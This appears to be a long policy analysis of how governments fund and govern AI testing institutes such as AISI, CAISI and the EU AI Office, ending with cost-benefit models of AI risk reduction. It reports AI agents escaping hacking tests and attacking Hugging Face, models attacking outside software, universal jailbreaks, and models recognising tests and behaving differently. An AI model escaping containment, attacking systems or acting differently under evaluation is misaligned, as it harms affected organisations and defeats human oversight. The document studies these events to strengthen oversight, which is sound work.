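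People also need to watch the runs and have the authority to stop them. GPT-6.2 Astra once solved Zero Energy in little more than five hours, so a daily review of the logs could come after an attack had finished. Automatic monitoring can flag problems sooner, but someone has to act on the alerts. Staff should stop a run when in doubt, since repeating it would usually cost a few hundred dollars at most.

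The site needs a plan for cutting off any agent that escapes, preserving the evidence and warning the organisations the agent has reached. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Institutes and developers could shorten such delays by keeping a shared list of emergency contacts and identifying the internet addresses their tests use.

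Finally, the site has to protect the developer's secrets. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Details of how a developer trained a model could also help competitors. For now, evaluators mostly handle this by using equipment the developer provides. METR uses Anthropic's computers, and OpenAI will provide devices and a workspace for Transluce. This is safer than sending secrets to many small organisations, but it leaves the company being examined in charge of the equipment.

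A government could offer a test site that neither the developer nor the evaluator controls. The site would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, so it would need far better security than an ordinary research office. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) treats secure access for outside testers and secure infrastructure for evaluations as research problems. Public funders could reasonably pay for this research, because every evaluator could use the results.

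### Whether testing creates more risk than it removes

One could argue that governments shouldn't fund tests of dangerous abilities at all. The incidents of 2026 support this objection, because most of the agents involved were in hacking tests, and in several of these the testers had switched off safeguards that customers cannot switch off. More testing sites also create more opportunities for mistakes. If each of ten institutes had a 5% chance of a serious escape every year, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. With one shared site, it would be 5%, if the extra work did not make the site less safe.

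However, a model has the same abilities whether or not anyone tests it. Its developer will probably still use it internally, and others may soon have something similar. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted by Help Net Security, cites AISI reporting that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones. Governments that refused to test the closed models would then learn what they can do only after anyone could run similar ones without safeguards.

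The known escapes have also done limited damage, and testers have learned from them. AISI's July runs led directly to its simulation of the same behaviour, which revealed GPT-6 Astra's tendency to attack outside software. According to Bengio and colleagues, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. This suggests testing can become much safer without stopping. However, well-funded organisations failed to use those methods, so funders should not assume testers will adopt them without being prompted.

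The risk also varies a lot between tests. A simulation like AISI's exposes no real system and is safe enough to fund widely, even though models sometimes notice that the setting is artificial. Hacking tests with safeguards off and a live connection are much more dangerous, and a funder could restrict them to a few sites that have passed an independent inspection. The funder could also ask what another run would add. After GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, AISI would have learned very little about the model's ability from a thirteenth.

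## Who the evaluators answer to and who acts on their findings

AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office can each find that a model is dangerous, but they report to different people, and only the EU AI Office can force a developer to respond. The table compares the three arrangements as of late 2026.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | The science department | The Commerce Department, with officials also reporting to the White House | The European Commission |
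| Law that sets out its role | None | None | The AI Act |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory since August 2026 |
| What it can do if a developer ignores a finding | Tell ministers or publish | Tell other officials | Propose an order, a fine or a withdrawal from sale |
| Publication of test results | Frequent | None since June 2026 | No duty to publish |

### How developers respond to AISI's tests

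AISI cannot block or delay a model's release. It tells the developer what it has found, and the developer decides what to do. The best-documented changes developers have made in response are to safeguards against misuse. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had strengthened its protections against biological misuse using more than a dozen detailed reports from AISI on their weaknesses. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had got past its filters by disguising harmful requests. It redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

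CAISI, the American centre, had a similar success that summer when it found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

The tests' overall effect on safeguards is harder to judge. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports a roughly 40-fold improvement, based on how long AISI's specialists took to get round the safeguards of two models. Developers were also working on safeguards for their own reasons, so AISI can claim only part of the credit. Progress was also uneven. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety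 rules, for every system it tested, and that more capable models did not necessarily have better safeguards.

Developers can usually fix a weak filter without delaying a launch, but fixing a bad tendency in the model itself is more expensive because it may require retraining. When AISI found that GPT-6 Astra often attacked outside software in simulations, OpenAI reported the result in the model's system card and released the model with its cyber classifiers on. That may have been reasonable, since the classifiers probably block many such attacks. But OpenAI alone made the decision, and AISI could not have stopped the release.

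### How findings reach ministers and Parliament

Ministers can act on a result even if the developer does not. On 15 April 2026, two ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming capable of hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. The Record reports that the letter cited AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI had published days earlier. This is a clear example of a public test leading to government action, although the ministers warned the businesses at risk rather than regulating the developer.

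Parliament has had more trouble getting answers. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director on 7 September to complain that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting. In a letter published by UK Parliament, another committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face. AISI answers to ministers first, so MPs learn what it knows mainly from its publications.

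### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors gave the government the institute's most serious warning so far in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the main passages. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

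Their concern was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more capable system, which then develops the next. They wrote that this had "come a lot closer in recent months". Their evidence, which Inc. Russia describes in detail, combined three years of AISI's research with figures from developers and independent organisations. Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher oversaw AI agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays every day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. Neither figure shows that AI can run the whole process, and Anthropic had not observed fully autonomous development of a new model.

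The directors' argument applies even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company has to let other AI systems do some of the checking. Those systems may miss an error, which may then affect the next generation of models, and those models will do even more of the work. Suppose people can check 100 of the 200 experiments a company runs each week. If the number of experiments grows twelvefold, as the amount of agent work per OpenAI researcher roughly did, people can check only about 4% of them.

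The letter also warned that governments can learn about an ability late, because companies use their strongest models internally first.

The directors acknowledged that a shortage of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures came from developers' own assessments, which is a significant weakness in a warning from an institute meant to provide independent evidence.

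### The British response

Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, presented the warning to a parliamentary committee the next day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails on which he wants international agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about what they know of the risks, and report incidents quickly.
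3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Alignment researchers do not yet know how to guarantee the first guardrail, but governments could turn the second and third into law now. Burnham instead asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The cyber security and resilience bill he promised to pass aims to protect essential services from attacks and does not give AISI power over AI models.

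Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact". IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November 2027, a year after the letter. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about sixfold between the letter and the summit. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit before acting. The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements, so even a successful compact would depend on national governments to carry it out.

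AISI promised to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026. According to Inc. Russia, the standards would be voluntary and cover the monitoring of advanced models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. A common standard would at least make it easier to see which companies fall short, and legislators could later make it compulsory.

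Britain has been slow to take that step. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the government for still not introducing a bill, and proposed AISI as the regulator. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the government rejected a call from more than 70 MPs and peers to ban superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. A month later, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

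AISI is arguably more effective without regulatory powers. A developer may show a friendly tester a weakness that it would hide from a regulator, and the fixes of 2025 came from voluntary cooperation. Giving the powers to another body would preserve some of that trust, but only if AISI could withhold some findings from the regulator, including evidence of a breach. Before developers started sharing findings, Parliament would have to decide which ones AISI must pass on.

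It is hard to tell how much the letter itself changed government policy. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times, which said AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office. It also cites the commentator Tom Ough, who credits both the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions a few days earlier with changing Burnham's mind. It was useful for Burnham to have an institute ready to explain the danger when the attack made him pay attention to it, but that does not show that the letter alone moved the government.

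### CAISI's loss of independence

The American centre lost much of its independence in a few months. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Around the same time, according to CNA's summary of a report by The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

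In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. ABC News reports that members of Congress began asking why in August.

The June decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models shows how little influence CAISI had. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, then formally imposed export controls. But according to Transformer, the decision was actually the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary, a former AI adviser and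 several business leaders. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic, while more senior officials pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access to the models.

Transformer also describes CAISI as peripheral to the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. Nobody outside the government can tell whether any of these decisions matched CAISI's findings. Officials may have had good reasons to go further than the tests suggested, or they may have ignored the tests. Publishing the findings would have helped Congress find out which.

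Transformer's account deserves some caution because it relies partly on unnamed sources and because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety research. But the Associated Press separately reported the director's dismissal and the end of publication in an article carried by ABC News.

Fall resigned in July. On 12 October, CNA reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

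### Politicisation or influence

Critics fear that political appointees will change or suppress findings to please AI companies. They also worry that the White House will politicise decisions on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she would prefer "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy.

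Supporters of the move reply that closeness could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, since CAISI had little influence when it was further away. British experience partly supports it. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and the institute's findings seem to reach the top of government quickly.

AISI has kept publishing, and it even disclosed the July incident in its own tests a week after discovering it. CAISI stopped publishing and then moved closer to the White House, so an official who disliked a result could now suppress it without anyone noticing. By early November, CAISI had received no additional money.

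AISI is not fully protected from this. Burnham asked the institute to publish its November letter, so a prime minister who found the warning inconvenient could probably have kept it private.

### What the American bills would change

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would write the centre's existing work into law. This would make it harder for a future administration to close CAISSI or take away its main tasks, and researchers might be more willing to join a permanent body. The bill would also require a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. It would not require developers to submit their models for testing.

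Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon. Transformer explains that the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience with national security work. But the White House could interfere with any of these departments, so moving the centre would not make it independent.

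The Great American AI Act would go further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have published a draft but not introduced it. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license independent organisations to audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

Auditors would then report their findings to the developer, which could still release the model unchanged. The system would help mainly by setting minimum standards for auditors and making it harder for a company to claim it didn't know about a danger. The draft lost most of its Democratic support because it would also have overridden state AI laws too broadly.

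### What the EU can compel

The EU AI Office has powers that the other two bodies lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

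The office usually begins by asking a developer for documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is following the law, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An independent scientific panel can also trigger an investigation by sending the office an alert. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including its source code.

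After an evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine developers that break the rules, give misleading information or refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a large developer, the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' sales. If obeying an order would delay a product and cost the developer 20 days' sales, it would lose less by disobeying, even if it were certain to be fined the maximum. Withdrawal from the market is a much stronger threat, because the developer would lose all its European sales until it complied.

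Four months after the powers took effect, there was little public evidence of how the Commission would use them. Fining a developer takes time because the Commission must first send it preliminary findings and hear its defence. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act. Most large developers have signed the code of practice that explains how to follow the Act, so the office can judge them by a common standard. Meta refused to sign and must show in some other way that it complies.

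The powers may also not cover the most worrying models. According to the Act's preamble, the rules should generally not apply to a model that a developer uses only for internal processes that are not essential to its products and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a research model fits this description. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model, although the attack would weaken any argument that the model affected nobody outside the company.

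The AI Office also faces political pressure. It is part of the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States and wants European companies to adopt AI. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in an advertising case in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. An order to withdraw a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction. The Commission would also have to defend its evaluation in court, which gives it a reason to test carefully but may slow it down.

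### Dependence on developers

Because developers grant access voluntarily, AISI or CAISI could lose the chance to test a developer's next model if it publishes a critical report. On 4 August 2026, for example, AISI published its report on the July incident, in which Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) and other reports.

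IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, and that American organisations got access. No evidence links the decision to the August report, and British officials suspected a wider protectionist shift. But AISI's staff know that a developer can exclude them, which could influence how they word the next report even if nobody threatens them.

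The British government could do little about it. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that when the Liberal Democrat leader raised the matter in Parliament, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security. The Cabinet Office stressed that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic.

Evaluators' confidentiality agreements protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but outsiders cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or merely embarrassed the company. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluators will produce meaningful oversight.

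People also move between governments and developers. Rishi Sunak, AISI's founder, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. In *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that reviews former ministers' jobs agreed that many of his decisions in office had affected the technology and AI sectors. Matt Clifford, who chairs the research agency ARIA and once advised the prime minister on AI, also took a global lobbying role, and a parliamentary committee wrote to ministers to express concern.

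The worry about such moves is that officials who hope to work for a developer later will avoid offending it now, though the moves do not prove that anyone changed a decision in return for a job. A ban on hiring from developers would deprive an institute of much of its expertise. For example, CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead research on aligning models at OpenAI. A waiting period before staff can join a company they have tested would address the problem more directly, but would also make it harder to recruit people on government pay.

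Developers' gifts to the Alignment Project and their free credits for Britain's biosecurity laboratory create further ties. The government also wants the companies' investment. In February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both AISI's new name and an agreement with Anthropic to help grow the economy. A minister who has just announced a partnership with a company may not welcome a report that the company's newest model is dangerous.

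### The charge that evaluators are partisan

Some American conservatives see a different kind of capture. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that AI safety experts resemble those who fought disinformation on social media, whose field it calls a censorship industry. It claims that companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors pay for journalism about them, and the evaluators gain power from the resulting fear. Its examples include METR. METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, and the group works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government.

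The political views of METR's chief executive are not evidence that its measurements are wrong. Researchers with other politics could check whether a model broke into a test network by repeating the test. British ministers have also kept AISI away from the subjects that worry the foundation most. When Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute, he said that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The unanimous committee vote for H.R. 9363 showed that testing also has support in both parties.

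The foundation is more convincing when it points to overlapping funders, such as Coefficient Giving, which supports both safety research and Transformer. Such links can narrow the range of opinions people hear even if everyone is honest. Public money would make evaluators less dependent on private donors, but it would not satisfy the foundation, which also treats RAND's federal funding as a reason for suspicion.

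Politics is more likely to affect how evaluators interpret results than the results themselves. AISI's statement that AI may outpace human control is a judgement, and another group of experts could look at the same tests and be less worried. An institute can guard against this by publishing its measurements separately from its conclusions and asking sceptics to review both.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

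The best evidence on independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some of the factories were assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

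The experiment supports paying evaluators from a source the developer does not control and having someone else repeat part of their work. AI tests are harder to repeat than pollution measurements, because the developer may change the model. The factories in the experiment also faced a regulator that could punish them, so it does not show that honest reports would have the same effect in Britain.

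There is also a fairly strong case for requiring institutes to publish their findings. Suppose a fifth of models have a serious flaw and an institute finds all of them. If it must publish every result, people can assume that a model without a bad report passed. If ministers suppress half of the bad reports, one in nine models without a bad report has a serious flaw that the government knows about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept what AI systems produce purely on faith in institutions. An institute could publish a summary promptly and give the dangerous details only to officials with security clearance.

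Requiring a reply to AISI's findings would strengthen a requirement to publish them. Like AISI, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has no power to regulate the industry it examines. But the law requires the transportation secretary to answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. By the board's own count, regulators and companies have acted on about four-fifths of its recommendations. Parliament could similarly require developers and ministers to respond to AISI's serious findings, without making the institute a regulator. The board's task is easier in one respect, because it usually makes its recommendations after a crash.

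A statutory basis offers limited protection. In August 2025, Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report, although the law gives that post a four-year term. The bureau still published its next jobs report on schedule. A law that only establishes CAISI could leave its director just as easy to dismiss, so Congress should also write a publication schedule into the law. AISI has no statutory basis, and a minister changed its name and public emphasis in a single speech.

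Multi-year funding makes it easier to hire people, but the events of 2026 provide little evidence that it protects independence. The administration removed CAISI's director and stopped its reports while its annual appropriation stayed the same, so a longer budget would not have prevented either action. Multi-year funding would matter more if a government tried to punish an institute by cutting its budget.

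AISI's exclusion from several models in September 2026 shows the need for compulsory access, but evidence that it works for AI will have to come from the EU. In IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the technology executive Stuart Harvey proposes making transparency a condition of doing business in Britain. Britain could do the same for access, but a developer might give up the British market rather than comply. Washington could also order the developer to withhold a model that British law required it to share. The September dispute ended because the White House changed its mind, which a British law alone could not have guaranteed.

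## How much risk the spending could remove

A failure at any link between public money and lower risk undoes the others, so the links multiply:

risk removed = r × f × a × c

Here r is the chance of disaster without the spending, f is the chance that the work finds the problem or a remedy in time, a is the chance that somebody then acts on it well enough to prevent the disaster, and c is the share of the benefit that would not have happened anyway.

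Suppose r is 1%, f is 0.2, a is 0.3 and c is 0.25. The spending then removes 0.015 percentage points of risk. If the disaster would kill one million people and each life is worth $10 million, a value that American agencies commonly use, the reduction is worth $1.5 billion. A budget of $100 million breaks even at

r = $100 million / ($10 trillion × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25) ≈ 0.07%

The budget has to cover the same period as r. If r is the risk over ten years and an institute spends $100 million a year, the break-even point rises to about 0.7%.

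The benefit depends heavily on whether people act on the findings. If a is 0.01 instead of 0.3, the work is worth $50 million, half its cost, and if a is zero, the work is worth nothing, however good the tests are.

The size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. If it would kill all eight billion people, the same $100 million would break even at a risk of about 1 in 12 million. Almost any programme would pass that test, so it wouldn't help in choosing between them, which is a reason to assume a smaller disaster. The benefit is also spread across the world, and Britain has less than 1% of the world's people. A British government that counted only British lives would therefore value the $1.5 billion benefit at less than $15 million.

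### Estimates of the chance of disaster

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends it in an *FAQ* by pointing out that four different wordings produced similar medians, with only one as high as 10%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

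Some people who work on alignment are far more worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who left AISI to found Resolution, puts it at about 50% over an unspecified period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. At the other extreme, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%.

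Most of these figures could be lower than r because they cover extinction or permanent disempowerment, which is much less likely than a disaster that kills a million people. They could also be higher, because they usually include misuse as well as loss of control. Respondents have presumably allowed for the safety work they expect, whereas r is the risk without the extra spending.

Estimated probabilities are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 70%. These figures suggest that serious accidents and attacks are likely, but they are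 little help in estimating the risk of losing control of AI, because a single cyberattack by criminals using AI could count as such an event.

The results also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the researchers' survey. People who go to an event about AI and extinction are more likely to be worried about it already, and the same may be true, to a lesser degree, of people who choose to work on alignment.

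### Why some researchers reject these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such estimates. They say an insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but nothing comparable to human extinction from AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining a record of small impacts with physics, but nobody has a reliable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. That leaves personal judgement as the basis for an estimate, and people's judgements differ enormously.

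Their main evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The upper-quartile estimate among experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters.

A good track record does not help much in choosing whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second may overestimate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times over, yet the two differ only on very rare events. If ε is the lowest probability that the second forecaster ever gives, the average gap between their scores on a standard logarithmic scale is roughly ε². The random variation in an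 average over N forecasts is about √(0.1/N). For the gap to stand out,

√(0.1/N) must be much smaller than ε², so N is of the order of 1/ε⁴

If ε is 0.01, this comes to about 100 million forecasts. Nobody will ever make that many, so forecasters who exaggerate rare risks can keep excellent reputations.

This is a strong argument against treating 1% as a measurement. It does not show that the true figure is close to zero, and it weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

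The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives a separate reason to expect a low r. Organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that misreads its instructions should fail long before it can do great harm. This describes well how a hospital or a bank buys software, but it fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because nobody had trusted those agents with anything outside a test.

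The attack has not settled the argument. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But it accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. The value of r depends on the damage, not on volition. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* takes the middle position that the percentages are guesswork but the fears behind them are sincere rather than a marketing trick.

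Despite their objections, Narayanan and Kapoor support spending on research. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. They want governments to choose policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible, including funding for research on AI risks. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he is glad that people are studying existential threats.

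However, the two would spend the money differently. They think safety research focuses too much on what models can do and too little on questions such as how criminals actually use them.

Their argument also implies that the formula undervalues some research. Research showing that the danger is negligible would remove no risk, so its value under the formula would be zero, but it could still save a great deal by making expensive precautions unnecessary.

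### Evidence for the other factors

A value of 0.2 for f is a guess, because the evidence consists of individual successes and failures, from which nobody can calculate a rate. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI found that the model tended to attack outside software, but only after earlier models had done something similar on AISI's own systems. Uuk and colleagues warn that differences between experiments and real use make current evaluations less reliable for regulators. They also describe a passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer supervise them effectively. Testing one model at a time would probably miss this.

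The evidence for *a* comes mostly from repairs that were easy for developers to make. No developer has yet had to decide whether to give up a major product because a public institute found that nobody can control it, so 0.3 may be too high. People may also act on the wrong lesson. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face attack is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. A rule that doesn't address the cause of a failure does not increase *a*.

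There is even less evidence about c, because estimating it requires knowing what developers and donors would have done without the public money. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra critical for cybersecurity before AISI published its results, so c was probably low for that finding. c should be higher for comparisons between companies and for work with secret information, and it falls as private giving grows.

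The table shows how much these guesses matter. The cautious and hopeful values are assumptions that a reasonable person could hold.

| | Cautious | Worked example | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, chance of disaster | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| f, finds the problem or a remedy in time | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| a, somebody acts on it | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| c, would not have happened anyway | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
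| Value if one million people would die | $2.5 million | $1.5 billion | $75 billion |

The hopeful answer is 30,000 times the cautious one. Disagreement about r accounts for only a factor of 50, and the rest comes from f, a and c, which get much less attention in public debate. Governments can also influence these three, for example by negotiating better access to models or requiring developers to respond to findings.

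### What crash testing achieved

Public testing has worked elsewhere. The US government has crashed new cars into a barrier and published the results since the late 1970s. In 1994 Charles Kahane, a statistician at the road safety agency, compared the scores with real head-on collisions and found that they reflected drivers' risk of dying. When two cars of similar weight collided, a driver wearing a seat belt was roughly 20% to 25% less likely to die in a car with a good score than in one with a poor score.

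Cars also became safer in frontal crashes during the programme's early years. Publishing the scores was probably one cause, since it gave manufacturers a reason to improve them. But safety standards and engineering were changing at the same time, so the tests cannot account for all of the improvement. Kahane's comparison is good evidence about f in the formula, but much weaker evidence about a and c.

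AI testing lacks most of what made this comparison possible, including a record of accidents. To detect a fall in risk from 1% to 0.985% with the usual statistical confidence, researchers would need to observe about seven million histories with the spending and seven million without it.

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and its developer may update it the following week. The closest parallel is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to study records of real use, which developers control.

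Finally, when a crash test misses a weakness, some people die, and engineers find the weakness in the accident statistics and correct the design. An unrecoverable loss of control of AI would leave no chance to improve the test.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

The economist Charles Jones approaches the question from the other end, by asking how much a whole society should be willing to pay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI poses a single risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period, and that spending during the period lowers it:

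δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, x is the share of GDP spent each year, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. He values an American life at $10 million and ignores future generations.

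People should keep spending until another dollar is worth as much to them as ordinary consumption. At that point the share of GDP they spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

The first term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries rough values of 0.01 for η, 1% for the risk and 180 for V, which give 1.8% of GDP. His full baseline gives 15.8%.

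Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or the spending hardly reduced it. According to Gilson (2026), 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Gilson quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

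The model's main weakness is that Jones assumes, without data, that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The model also has no equivalent of *a*, since spending lowers the risk without any developer having to accept a finding. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that work of this kind assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

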